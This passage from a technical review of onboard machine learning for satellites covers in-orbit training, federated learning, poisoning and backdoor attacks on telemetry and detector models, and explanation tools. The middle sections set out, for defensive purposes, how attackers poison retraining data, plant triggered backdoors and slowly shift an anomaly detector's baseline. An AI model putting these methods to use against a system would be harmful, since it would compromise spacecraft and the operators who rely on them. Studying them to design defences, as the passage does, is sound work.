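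F1 = 2 × 0.85 × 1 ÷ (0.85 + 1) = 0.919

| Model | Cloudy images recognised, of 17 | Clear images recognised, of 3 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 0.100 |
| Original with rescaled scores and a new threshold | 7 | 1 | 0.538 |
| After training in orbit | 17 | 2 | 0.971 |
| Always "cloudy" | 17 | 0 | 0.919 |

The trained model classified two more images correctly than a constant answer of "cloudy" would, both of them clear. To see how much the scores depended on individual images, the team redrew the test set 5,000 times, sampling with replacement from the same 17 cloudy and 3 clear images. The model's F1 was between 0.919 and 1 in 95% of the redraws. The lower end equals the score for always answering "cloudy", because in about one redraw in 27, every clear image is a copy of the one the model got wrong.

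AUROC rose from 0.284 to 0.794, but the ranges, 0 to 0.765 and 0.412 to 1, overlap widely. Only three of the 20 test images were clear, which leaves just 51 pairs of a cloudy and a clear image to rank. The old model's AUROC was much higher on the full set of 128 images, at 0.555, so some of the apparent gain is probably luck. Weather records supplied 16 of the 20 test labels, so any systematic error in that method could affect both the training and the test.

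The direction of the change is harder to explain. All ten training labels were "clear", so the formula should have lowered the scores of images like those ten. Instead, the number of test images classified as cloudy rose from 3 to 18 out of 20. Under the basic formula, an image's score can rise only if its features are largely opposite to those of the training images. The cause may have been the running averages that many networks use to rescale their features, which can keep updating during training even when the weights are frozen. The software could also have swapped the two labels. Joukhadar and colleagues offer no explanation.

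The plan was to run the new model on all 118 images it had not trained on, 20 at a time, and then to train it further, but faults ended the mission after one run. The flight is good evidence that operators can change a model in orbit by sending up a handful of labels, but weak evidence that this change improved the model. A later mission could avoid much of this doubt by training on equal numbers of cloudy and clear images, which would also reduce the risk of catastrophic forgetting.

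### Edge Node Lite learns to find the Moon

In *Learning in Orbit*, Lupu, Grauer and colleagues (2026) let a model trained in orbit steer the spacecraft. Their experiment, Edge Node Lite, flew on a CubeSat with a heat-sensing camera and a small graphics processor of the kind used in robots. The model had to mark which pixels of an image showed the Moon.

The satellite sent images down, people marked the Moon in 40 of them, and the team uploaded the labels on 30 July 2025. On 8 August, the satellite trained the network on board in about 13 minutes. The labels took up 172 kilobytes, while a new set of weights would have taken 6.5 megabytes, about 38 times as much. Forty images could be enough because the network had already learned general visual features on Earth, where the team trained it to imitate a larger model on about 14 million images.

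The team scored the model by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap measure used for WorldFloods, averaged over the two classes, Moon and background. The mean (mIoU) was above 0.9, where 1 is perfect. The test set had only eight images, 20% of the 40. Background fills most of each image and is easy to get right. A background IoU of 0.99 and a Moon IoU of 0.81 would average 0.90, so the mean alone doesn't show how accurately the model outlined the Moon.

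Pointing the satellite at the Moon proved harder. The program crashed on the first attempt in November. In December and early January, the satellite swung from side to side instead of settling. One cause was the control gain g, which sets how far the satellite turns for a given error. If it turns by g times the error, then ideally

remaining error = (1 − g) × old error

The gain was mistakenly set to 2. With the Moon 10 pixels to the left, the satellite aimed 20 pixels to the left and ended up with the Moon 10 pixels to the right. The camera software also queued up to four images at one image per second, so the program reacted to where the Moon had been several seconds earlier. With that delay, even a gain of 1 can make a satellite overshoot. The team corrected the settings from the ground over several runs.

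| Run in January 2026 | Images per second | Images in the queue | Gain | Average error in the first three minutes (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 January | 1 | 4 | 2 | 200 |
| 9 January | 1 | 1 | 2 | 580 |
| 10 January | 2 | 1 | 1 | 177 |
| 26 January | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 30 January | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 14 |

The average error fell sharply only when the gain dropped to 0.5. The team also switched off a filter that smoothed the commands over four seconds on that run, so the lower gain may not be the only cause. All five runs used weights from a further training session on 15 December, so new training did not cause the improvement. Good segmentation scores had not revealed the problem because they measured the model on single images, without the delays and the motion that followed each command.

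The satellite had protections against damaged files and bad software too. Its file system, OpenZFS, stores a checksum with each block of data, so it can detect corruption when it reads a file. It kept two copies of critical operating-system files and could repair one from the other. It also held a snapshot of all files as they were at launch, and a separate small processor could trigger a reset to that state. This reset would remove the new weights and any faults in them, but also any security patches installed since launch.

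Lupu and colleagues checked every file six and twelve months after launch and found no corruption. The result is encouraging, but this was not a hard test, because the storage drive had been on for only about 45 hours in that year and the orbit has relatively little radiation. Running continuously for ten years would strain the same design far more.

### Learning across a fleet

An operator with many satellites could let them learn from one another. In federated learning, each satellite trains a copy of the same model on its own data and shares the changed weights, not the data. A coordinator, on the ground or on one of the satellites, combines the copies into a new shared model and sends it back for another round. A common way to combine them is an average that counts each satellite in proportion to its number of training examples:

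w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n_Kw_K) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K)

Suppose one satellite trained on 300 images and ended with a particular weight at 0.2, and another trained on 100 and ended with the same weight at 0.6. The new shared weight is (300 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.6) ÷ 400 = 0.3.

Averaging works best when the satellites collect similar data. If one has a badly worn camera, its changes may suit that camera but make the model worse for the other satellites. One remedy is to share most of the network and let each satellite train its own last layer for its camera. *On-Orbit Space AI* (Wang, 2026) lists differing data, drift and intermittent contact among the problems that a method for satellites has to handle. An attacker who compromises a satellite could also use it to send harmful changes.

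Sharing weights can also be slow. If SpIRIT's whole network had taken part, each round would have taken 10 days to send its weights down and 100 days to receive the shared model, and training normally takes many rounds. Fast links between satellites would help greatly. *CroSatFL* (2026) argues that laser links often give satellites enough contact to cooperate without waiting for a ground station, though power, heat and memory still limit how much each satellite can train.

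So far, federated learning in space has been shown mainly between Earth and the International Space Station. In *Using Federated Learning to Overcome Data Gravity in Space*, Casaletto, Mackintosh and colleagues trained models on data divided between a computer on the station and the cloud. All of the data came from Earth, and the team sent half of it up for the experiment. *Expanding Space Exploration Training Offworld* (Cowing, 2025) reports that on 15 March 2024 largely the same group trained classifiers between Earth and the station, using real biomedical data and synthetic data. The station sent its model down as a file, a computer on Earth combined it with the ground model, and the result went back up for the next round. These experiments show that the exchange works over a space link, but they had only one participant in space, on a crewed station with much better communications than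 a small satellite.

The results for whole fleets come from simulations and ground tests. *Bringing Federated Learning to Space* (Kim, Svoboda and Lane, 2025) simulated constellations of up to 100 satellites and cut training from about three months to about ten days, with accuracy above 80%. *OrbitalBrain* combines local training with some exchange of data between satellites. In evaluations, it reached a given accuracy 1.5 to 12.4 times as fast as ground-based or federated alternatives. ESA (2022) published a test of federated learning on rover computers in an artificial lunar landscape, with deliberate network delays.

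Gómez and Meoni simulated satellites that learn together to compress images. The training needs no labels, because each satellite can measure its error by restoring a compressed image and comparing it with the original. Such tasks suit a fleet much better than cloud or fire detection, where someone still has to label the images.

Suitable hardware is already in orbit. China launched the first 12 satellites of a planned computing constellation in May 2025. *China tests AI satellite swarm for space-based computing* (Seibo, 2026) reports that they run ten AI models and have demonstrated links between satellites. However, training one model across linked satellites is harder than running models on them.

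### Where to train

The flights so far have mixed the two approaches. *Intelligent Spectrum Management in Satellite Communications* calls this hybrid training, in which engineers train a model on the ground and the satellite then adjusts it with local data. An operator still has to decide how much of the adjustment to do on board.

| | Training on the ground | Training on board |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | Images or features go down, weights go up | Labels go up, and a few results come down for checking |
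| Power on the satellite | Needed mainly for the radio | Needed for the training itself, with short peaks |
| Testing | Full tests before the upload | Tests on the satellite, or on the ground after downloading the new weights |
| Speed | Limited by transfers and labelling | Minutes of training, once the labels arrive |

The bandwidth argument for training on board depends almost entirely on the radio's data rate. Izzo and colleagues report that OPS-SAT had a transmitter rated at 50 megabits per second. At that speed, the 128 images that SpIRIT would have needed 830 days to send would take a little over two minutes. An operator with such a link has little reason to save bandwidth by training on board.

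Energy may be less of a problem than peak power. Edge Node Lite's computer ran in a 15-watt mode, so 13 minutes of training used at most about 3.3 watt-hours, and the processor warmed by only 1 to 4 °C. But in an earlier test on the ground, training had made the same type of computer shut down after about 30 seconds. Engineers had checked the power supply with a long calculation that used more power on average than training did, but training had brief spikes that the supply couldn't meet. The engineers fixed this by lowering the computer's power mode from 20 to 15 watts. The spikes could cause trouble again on an old satellite with a weakened battery, so operators should repeat the ground test with the battery's present limits before each training run.

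The strongest reason to train a model on the ground is that engineers can test it on thousands of images and on a copy of the hardware before it reaches the satellite. Wang rates ground-based AI as the easiest to deploy and verify, AI on a single satellite as harder, and federated learning as harder still, though these ratings are judgements rather than measurements. SpIRIT's unexplained result is consistent with them. Its training images stayed in orbit, so nobody on Earth could repeat the training to see what had happened.

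Operators can reduce this disadvantage by sending up a separate set of labels for testing, with plenty of examples of each class, since labels take up very little space. The new model can stay in shadow mode until it does at least as well as the old one on the test images. If only the last layer has changed, the machine can also send down the new weights for engineers to inspect and keep on record.

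Training on board has less of a speed advantage than the 13-minute figure suggests. Edge Node Lite's labels were on the satellite for nine days before the first training run, and SpIRIT took several weeks just to run its original model on the 128 images. Training on board gives a quick response only if the labels also come from the machine, for example from a second sensor or a calibration sample.

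For a satellite with a reasonable link, training on the ground is therefore the better default. Training on board makes most sense for small corrections on a machine with a very slow link and a dependable source of labels. A deep-space probe may need both during one mission, because its link slows as it moves away from Earth. Its builders could install the training software before launch and leave it switched off until sending data back takes too long.

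## Attacks on onboard models and on the way they learn

An intruder who gets into a remote system, whether through the ground segment, the radio or a supplier, can attack its learned models as well as its ordinary software. The damage and the repair depend on what the intruder changes.

| What the attacker changes | Example with a fire detector | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The input | Altering images on their way from the camera, so that fires look like bare ground | Restore clean images, since the model is undamaged |
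| The stored weights | Replacing the file of weights | Reload a signed copy |
| The data or settings used for retraining | Labelling images of fires as "no fire" | Return to a version trained before the tampering, and find the bad data |

An attacker can poison a model by corrupting the data or labels it learns from. Signatures stop an outsider from replacing the weights, but not from poisoning the model, because the operator's own engineers would train and sign the poisoned version. Poisoning can also install a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until its input contains a pattern that only the attacker knows.

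### The 2024 simulation

*Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft* (Thummala, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes two attacks tested in a simulation that ran NASA's open-source flight software.

In one attack, malware targeted a program that was learning to predict changes in a spacecraft's velocity from sensor data. The malware raised the program's learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to between 0.5 and 0.9. The mean squared error was close to zero at a learning rate of 0.001 and reached about 8.8 × 10²⁵ after the attack. But the untampered program had already failed at a rate of 0.05, with an error of about 3 × 10²², so the test confirms what engineers already know, that oversized steps ruin training. Any admission gate would reject such a model, so the attack is dangerous mainly on a machine that retrains itself and uses the new model without testing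 it.

The other attack changed the input. The team took video frames from the Mars landing of NASA's Perseverance rover and used a crater classifier as a stand-in for the rover's landing system. Malware added random noise to each frame before the classifier received it. Without the noise, the classifier recognised unsafe landing spots with more than 50% confidence, but it could not find the craters in the noisy frames. Thummala and colleagues give no overall accuracy figure, so the size of the decline is unclear.

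Neither test involved a real spacecraft. The velocity data came from one suborbital flight of Blue Origin's New Shepard rocket. Both attacks also assumed that the intruder already controlled software on board. Someone with that much control could do more harm by simpler means, and Thummala and colleagues expect them to prefer direct tampering to subtle tricks. The study shows that these attacks can run alongside real flight software, but it doesn't establish how likely they are.

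### Backdoors in a telemetry model

A newer test, run as an ESA competition, used real spacecraft telemetry and a type of model that ESA is considering for operations. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' paper, explains that telemetry models need regular retraining and that each round gives an attacker another chance to poison them.

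The organisers trained a clean model to forecast three telemetry channels, then made 45 further versions by fine-tuning it, hiding a backdoor in 44 of them. When a certain 12.5-hour pattern appeared in the recent telemetry, the model forecast that the pattern would soon recur. Without the pattern, the altered models behaved almost exactly like the clean one, so ordinary accuracy checks would not have exposed them. An attacker could use such a backdoor to make a model predict the same event repeatedly, which in the worst case might send a spacecraft into safe mode each time.

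In *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026) report poisoning only one-thirtieth of the 14-year telemetry record. That portion still covered nearly six months and made up half of the fine-tuning data. An attacker who could alter only a few days of data might not succeed.

The 217 competing teams had to reconstruct the hidden patterns. The best team's average error was 0.044, on a scale where 0 is perfect and a blank answer scores 0.173. Its method took about 13 hours for all 45 models, which is practical for a check on the ground before an upload. However, only half of the teams beat the blank answer, even though they had the clean model and knew how long the patterns were and how the backdoors behaved. A real inspector may lack these advantages. Kotowski and colleagues also warn that an apparent backdoor may come from ordinary drift or a new sequence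 of commands. Someone who knows the spacecraft has to judge whether the reconstructed pattern is hostile.

### How a slow attack becomes normal

A model that adapts to drift treats recent data as evidence of what is normal now. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) describes how an attacker could exploit this in a detector that keeps learning from a physical system's sensors. The attacker adds slightly unusual readings, waits for the detector to learn them, and then adds slightly more unusual ones, until the detector accepts a reading that would once have raised an alarm.

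The detector's memory largely determines how long this takes. Suppose that a detector accepts any reading within a distance r of the average of its past readings, and that it has n of them. If an attacker controls every new reading and places each one at the edge of the accepted range, the next reading moves the average by r ÷ (n + 1). If the detector never forgets, each later reading counts for less, and moving the average by a distance D takes about

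n × (e^(D/r) − 1) readings

With n = 1,000 and D = 5r, that is about 147,000 readings, or 2.8 years at one every ten minutes. Now suppose that the detector forgets old data by giving each new reading a fixed weight of 1/n. The attack then needs only

n × D/r readings

which is 5,000, or about 35 days. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) credits the exponential result for unlimited memory to Nelson and Joseph (2006), and calls it surprisingly optimistic. A long memory is therefore a good defence against slow poisoning, but it also keeps outdated examples after the hardware has really changed.

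Attackers can also hide poisoned examples in a genuine shift in the data. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) points out that this can slow the model's adaptation to the shift. The danger is greater where few data have labels, as on satellites, because the attack can use up experts' time on misleading examples.

### Poisoning the examples chosen for retraining

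Operators often label the most unfamiliar examples first, so an attacker can get data into the training set by making it look unfamiliar. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested this risk on malware. A classifier judged whether each program was harmful, and a separate drift detector picked the 500 most unfamiliar for a person to inspect. An attack had to get past both to succeed.

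Larger changes to the malicious programs made the attack more successful against the classifier alone, raising the success rate from about 78% to 100% on one dataset. With one of the drift detectors in place, very large changes could make the attack less successful, because the programs looked unusual enough to be flagged for inspection. Adding more poisoned examples sometimes reduced the attack's success too. A drift detector built on an ordinary classifier's internal features was much easier to evade than those built on a network trained to keep harmful and harmless programs far apart. An operator should therefore avoid a drift monitor that shares its features with the model it checks.

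Attackers can also target the old examples that an operator stores for replay. In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) mislabeled every example stored for an intrusion detector that monitors office network traffic, and accuracy fell from 0.9995 to 0.0053. A drop that large would be easy to notice, and a rollback would undo it.

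A backdoor in the same store was much harder to notice. Overall accuracy stayed above 0.97, while in six of nine measurements, 95–100% of the attacks carrying the secret pattern passed as harmless. The other three measurements gave impossible values above 100%, which Ariffin and colleagues attribute to their way of counting. The average F1 over all classes fell more than accuracy did, from 0.996 to 0.893 with the largest store, so a minimum score for each class might have given some warning. A better defence is to keep a signed digest of the stored examples and check it before each round of training. This protects against later tampering, but not against examples already poisoned when the operator stored them.

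When satellites learn together, a hostile update from one of them can look like an honest update that arrived late, according to *Satellite Intelligence* (2026). The paper lists finding a light enough check to tell the two apart as an open problem.

### Security detectors drift too

A learned attack detector is also a model, and it loses accuracy as attackers change their methods. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports results for a malware detector trained on three months of data and tested on each later month. Its AUROC stayed nearly perfect, never falling below 0.9986, but its false alarm rate rose. The alarm threshold was set to flag 0.1% of harmless programs, but it flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. Kinds of malware missing from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware. The detector caught 70–96% of these, compared with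 97–99% of the kinds in the training data.

In the last two months, the detector retrained monthly caught 99.5% of all malware, compared with 96.2% for the unchanged one. Operators should track how often a detector raises alarms at the threshold they use, because AUROC may not show a decline in detection.

The benefit of retraining fades, though. *DRIFT* (2026) examines detectors for the web addresses that malware generates automatically to contact its controllers. Detectors trained on 2023 data started with low error rates but became much worse within one or two years.

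These results give some support to Kaczmarek's claim that a detector trained before launch will become obsolete, but they come from ordinary computers, which face far more attacks than satellites do. The survey *Towards Resilient Intrusion Detection in CubeSats* (2026) notes that researchers have tested detectors on real telemetry from OPS-SAT but still need to try them in real operations. The rate at which detectors get worse in orbit is therefore still unknown.

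### Four small detectors compared

A detector on a satellite also has to run on a slow processor. *TinyML-Driven Cybersecurity for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Le, Tran and Le, June 2026) compared four small models that sort radio signals into normal traffic and five kinds of attack. The models received spectrograms, which are pictures of a signal's strength at each frequency over time. All the signals were synthetic, and 12 of the 300 test examples showed payload manipulation, in which an attacker alters the mission's data.

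| Model | Accuracy | Payload manipulation identified, of 12 | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 94.0% | 3 | 0.07 ms |
| Support vector machine | 94.3% | 4 | 0.10 ms |
| Small neural network | 94.7% | 4 | 0.10 ms |
| Random forest | 95.0% | 3 | 7.3 ms |

The difference in speed is large, but the accuracies differ by only three examples out of 300, too few to tell which model is more accurate. Le and colleagues favour logistic regression in their abstract and the small neural network in their conclusion.

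All four models separated normal traffic from attacks perfectly, and their only errors were mistaking one kind of attack for another. This result is suspiciously good because, in the paper's equations, payload manipulation adds almost nothing to the signal and normal traffic adds nothing, so the two should look nearly the same. The simulation probably marked the attacks in a way that a real attacker would not. The data also have no dates, so the comparison can't measure how quickly any of the models would drift.

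### Kaczmarek's detector that grows

Kaczmarek proposes a detector that changes its own structure in flight when it meets an unfamiliar attack. It uses a spiking neural network, whose artificial neurons exchange short pulses, and it adds neurons for patterns it represents poorly and removes those that contribute little. Changes to the network should increase

J = I(X;Y) − λC(W)

X is the sensor data and Y is the network's internal representation of that data. Their mutual information, I(X;Y), measures how much Y reveals about X. C(W) is the number of active connections, and λ is the penalty for the power and computing each one uses. Suppose that λ is 0.0001 bits and that 50 new neurons need 4,000 connections. The total penalty is 0.4 bits, so adding the neurons increases J only if I(X;Y) rises by more than 0.4 bits. The software can only estimate I(X;Y), from a store of recent flight data.

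Each change goes through six steps:

1. **Trigger.** The estimated information crosses a threshold and stays there for 90 seconds.
2. **Proposal.** The software designs a group of new neurons for the poorly represented data, or picks neurons to remove, and freezes the unrelated parts of the network.
3. **Sandbox.** The changed network runs in shadow mode for five time windows.
4. **Check.** On protected normal data and a fixed library of attack-like examples, it must raise false alarms at most 0.6% of the time, take at most 1.5 milliseconds, use at most 70 microjoules and improve F1 by at least 0.05.
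5. **Commit or rollback.** If it passes, it takes over. If not, the old network stays. Either way, the software waits ten minutes before trying again.
6. **Log.** The software records the trigger, the measurements, the decision and a digest of the change, so that operators can review it.

### How well the guards stop poisoning

Three safeguards are meant to stop an attacker from steering these changes: agreement between independent data channels, the 90-second waiting time, and a limit of two attempts a day.

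Agreement between channels is the strongest of them, because the attacker has to falsify several measurements consistently. But Kaczmarek states the rule in two ways. One version requires either two agreeing channels or a trigger that lasts 90 seconds before an update. The other always requires the 90 seconds, and also agreement if a second channel is available. Under the looser version, an attack that lasts for months meets the 90-second condition and needs no agreement between channels. The daily limit slows an attacker, but it still allows about 7,300 attempts in ten years.

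The check against protected data would catch many bad updates, but those data age. After five years of sensor wear, the stored examples of normal telemetry may no longer resemble current telemetry, and the check could then reject good updates. An update that recognises a new kind of attack may also show no improvement when tested against a fixed attack library.

The scheme assumes that the attacker can't alter the guards' code or the stored copies used for rollback. Kaczmarek says the scheme limits the effect of poisoning but doesn't remove the risk.

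### What the test of the growing detector found

Kaczmarek tested the design in a simulation of a space station near the Moon. An attacker slowly biased the sensor readings while keeping their average and spread normal over any short period. The detector added about 50 neurons and stabilized within 35 to 55 minutes.

| | Adaptive network | Unchanged network |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on the new attack | 0.72 ± 0.08 | 0.61 ± 0.09 |
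| F1 on the normal test set | 0.87 ± 0.03 | 0.87 ± 0.03 |
| Computing time per window | 2.1 ms | 3.5 ms |
| Energy per inference | 65.1 µJ | 62.8 µJ |

The improvement is plausible but uncertain, because the ranges overlap and the test covered only one attack. The safety checks rolled back 23% of the attempted changes.

The paper is also inconsistent about computing time. Both computing times exceed the 1.5-millisecond limit, although Kaczmarek writes that the adaptive network stayed within it. If the check had used the 2.1 milliseconds in the table, it would have rejected the update. It is also unclear why a network with extra neurons should run 40% faster.

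The trigger has a more basic problem. Kaczmarek first says that growth starts when the information falls below a threshold, which makes sense, since low information means that the network represents the data badly. But the step-by-step procedure requires

current information − normal information ≥ τ

where τ is the threshold. If the information falls from 2.0 bits to 1.5, the left side is −0.5, and it can never reach a positive τ. The subtraction is probably the wrong way round. The mistake is easy to fix, but an engineer who programmed the procedure as written would get a detector that ignores the attacks it was built for.

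### Ageing, fault or attack

Suppose the reading from a satellite's battery thermometer has risen by 2 °C in 20 weeks. The battery may be wearing out and running warmer, the thermometer may have drifted, or a heater may be stuck partly on. Or an attacker may be altering the readings, perhaps to train the fault detector to treat a hot battery as normal.

The trend alone can't settle it. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) notes that detectors which compare a drone's sensors with its predicted motion respond well to sudden jumps but miss a slow bias until it has built up. The operator should first rule out late or missing data, which *Digital Twin Degradation* (2026) treats as a harmless cause of apparent deviations. After that, further evidence can help:

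| Evidence | Ageing | Stuck heater | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second thermometer and heater current | Second thermometer agrees if the battery is warmer, disagrees if the sensor has drifted; current normal | Second thermometer agrees; current high | Altered reading disagrees with any the attacker left alone |
| Start of the trend | Gradual, over months or years | Often sudden, after the heater switched on | Often after an upload or an unexplained login |
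| Software records | Normal | Heater on when it should be off | Changed file digest, or a command the operator never sent |
| Ten-minute heater test | Expected rise, perhaps from a false starting point | Little or no extra rise | No rise if the attacker is replaying old data |

Turning on a battery heater can help distinguish a drifted thermometer from replayed readings. If the heater should warm the battery from 22 to 25 °C, a thermometer that reads 2 °C too high would go from 24 to 27 °C, while replayed readings would stay near 24 °C. Andersson and Dán (2026) automate this idea in *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*. Their software chooses actions that would best reveal which sensor an attacker controls, then stops using that sensor. They tested it only on an inverted pendulum, a standard balancing problem.

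Software records are most useful for telling a drifted thermometer from an altered one, because both disagree with the second thermometer. In *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that physical measurements alone can't reliably separate faults from attacks in power systems. They trace which program variables a suspicious measurement passed through and compare the result with the logs. They tested the method on five case studies, including one chosen to show how it can give the wrong answer.

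A capable attacker may defeat all of these tests. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) cites earlier work showing that false readings can pass such cross-checks if they fit the relationships between the sensors. An intruder with full control of the onboard computer could also falsify its logs.

If the cause remains unclear, the operator should choose actions that are safe in all three cases. These include charging the battery more gently, as if the higher temperature were real, and keeping data from the suspect weeks out of training. The operator can also compare the digests of all programs and weights with the records on the ground, and replace the command keys. The operator can reverse most of these steps later.

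### Freezing the model or letting it adapt

Attackers cannot poison a frozen model through its data, but the model still drifts, and an attacker who finds a blind spot can use it for the rest of the mission. A model that adapts can correct the blind spot, but its learning may also let an attacker create new ones.

A rough calculation shows how cautious to be. Suppose that a suspicious trend is either ageing or an attack. If it is ageing, leaving the model unchanged for another month costs 1 unit in extra false alarms. If it is an attack, letting the model learn the trend costs 100 units. With p as the probability of an attack, learning is the cheaper choice only if

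100 × p < 1 × (1 − p)

so p must be below about 1%. The costs are invented, but for a model that steers the satellite or protects its battery, the difference could easily be larger. Such a model should stay frozen between updates that people have tested and approved. A model that only ranks images can adapt more freely, provided that it can't delete any.

Fewer updates also give an attacker fewer chances. Monthly updates give 120 chances in ten years, compared with 7,300 under Kaczmarek's daily limit. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) similarly distinguishes attackers who can poison only a fixed number of training rounds from those who can keep doing so for as long as the model learns.

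The operator also needs a limit on the total change since a trusted early version. If each monthly update may raise an alarm threshold by 1%, the threshold can more than triple in ten years (1.01¹²⁰ ≈ 3.3) without any single update looking suspicious. Engineers should exceed the limit only when independent evidence, such as a calibration, explains the change.

Security detectors are the hardest case because an attacker can benefit whether the detector is frozen or keeps adapting. If the computer has room, a reasonable compromise is to run one of each side by side and raise an alarm when either does. The adapting detector can add alarms but can't suppress those of the frozen one. If each raises false alarms 0.6% of the time, the pair does so at most 1.2% of the time. Poisoning the adapting detector could still cause more false alarms or hide new kinds of attack, but the satellite would keep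 the protection it had at launch.

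## Explaining a remote system's decisions to its operators

When a model on a satellite raises an alarm or discards an image, operators on Earth may need to know why. They may want to diagnose an odd decision, check that a new model relies on sensible evidence before they accept it for use, or reconstruct an incident.

| Purpose | Data | Computing | Downlink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose an odd decision | The exact input, the model's version and examples of normal inputs | Hundreds or thousands of runs of the model | About 1 kilobyte for a short stretch of telemetry, or 150 for an image |
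| Judge a new model | Test inputs with known answers, and the old and new models | Many runs for every test input | Nothing beyond the test inputs |
| Reconstruct an incident | A dated record of inputs, decisions, commands and model versions | Little | A few kilobytes a day |

The satellite rarely has to compute the explanation itself, because engineers with the same weights can rerun the model on the ground if the satellite sends the exact input. Sixteen readings from each of 16 sensors take up about 1 kilobyte, which a 9,600-bit-per-second link can send in under a second. Onboard explanation is more useful when the input is too large to send or the satellite has to act before the next contact. *Embedded Spacecraft Fault Detection*, a thesis from Delft, takes this approach for small satellites that produce more telemetry than they can send. Its software checks temperatures on board and sends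 compact alert packets.

Operators can reconstruct an incident only if the system was already recording its decisions before anything went wrong. At 64 bytes per decision, recording 100 decisions a day adds 6.4 kilobytes to the daily downlink, which takes about five seconds to send.

### Dividing an alarm score among the sensors

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. One common method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they share a group's winnings among its members. The contribution of input i is

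φᵢ = sum over every group S that excludes i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the group S, and v(S) is the model's score when it receives only that group. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before input i. The second is the change in the score when i joins the group.

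Suppose a battery monitor gives an alarm score of 0.1 with neither reading, 0.4 with temperature alone, 0.2 with voltage alone and 0.9 with both. There are only two possible orders:

| Order | Temperature adds | Voltage adds |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature first | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |
| Voltage first | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The two contributions add up to 0.8, the difference between the full score and the starting score. Temperature alone adds 0.3 and voltage alone adds 0.1. The remaining 0.4 comes from their combination, and the method splits it equally between them. An operator who sees only the averages can't tell that the alarm depended on both readings being unusual at once.

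Most models can't run with a reading missing, so the software fills the gap with values from a reference set of normal data. If that set comes from an ageing machine's first year, ordinary wear may show up as a cause of every alarm in its sixth year.

The calculation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Sixteen inputs form 65,536 groups. If one run takes 2 milliseconds and the software averages over 100 reference examples, a single explanation takes 3.6 hours. SHAP, a widely used program, therefore estimates the values from a sample of groups or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model. Another program, LIME, changes the input slightly many times and fits a simple formula to the model's outputs.

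### Heat maps, counterfactuals and readable models

For images, engineers often use Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the areas that raised the score for a given answer. A late layer of an image network contains many coarse grids, each responding to a different pattern. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the score depends on each grid, sums the grids using those weights and keeps the positive parts. If the heat map for "cloud" is brightest in a corner that the lens always darkens, the model has probably learned to associate a camera fault with clouds. The map may have only 7 × 7 values, so sending it takes far less downlink capacity than sending the image.

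A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision, such as "there would have been no alarm if the battery had been at 27 °C instead of 31 °C". Operators can compare it with what they know about the hardware. The search for such a change may produce a combination of values that could never occur, such as a high current through a heater that is switched off. Some methods avoid this by replacing whole input channels with data from a real period of normal operation.

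A model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules, needs no separate explanation. One rule might raise an alarm whenever the battery is above 30 °C and its voltage is below 7.2 volts. Sheh and colleagues call an AI system transparent to the extent that people can work out why it made a decision, in enough detail to act on, with reasonable time and resources. By that standard, a decision tree with 5,000 branches isn't transparent, even though an engineer could read every branch.

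### How Perseverance's operators understand its plans

Planning software on NASA's Perseverance rover decides when the rover wakes, heats its motors and carries out each activity. The planner follows written rules, so another program can trace exactly why it left an activity out. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes Crosscheck, a tool that does this.

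The planner places activities one at a time in order of priority and never moves one it has placed, because the rover's processor is too slow to try many arrangements. When an activity is missing from the plan, Crosscheck first finds the step at which it stopped fitting. It reruns the planner with only the higher-priority half of the activities, then uses the result to halve the remaining range, and repeats this until it finds the step. For an activity ranked 40th, this takes about six runs.

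Crosscheck then looks for the smallest set of conflicting constraints. Suppose an hour-long observation may run only between 10:00 and 12:00 and must follow a drive that ends at 11:30. Either rule alone leaves enough time, but together they leave only 30 minutes. Crosscheck tests single constraints first, then pairs, then groups of three, the largest conflict the team had seen in realistic plans. If the battery is the problem, it lists the activities that used the most energy up to that time.

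The people who would plan the rover's days tried Crosscheck in weekly sessions. In most cases they could tell from its notes alone what to change, although they needed training on some of the scheduling terms. Agrawal and colleagues did not compare them with planners working without the tool, so the sessions are evidence that Crosscheck was usable, but they don't measure how much it helped.

The planner ran only on the ground until October 2023, when a version on the rover took over and operators also had to find out what the onboard version had done. *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Connell, Reich et al., 2025) lists the tools in use by February 2025. Before the uplink, Crosscheck still explains missing activities, and a simulator built from the rover's own flight software predicts how the day will go. Afterwards, a dashboard shows how the schedule changed during the day, and AutoRML rewrites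 the original plan with the latest timings from the rover so that the next simulation can start from the last known state.

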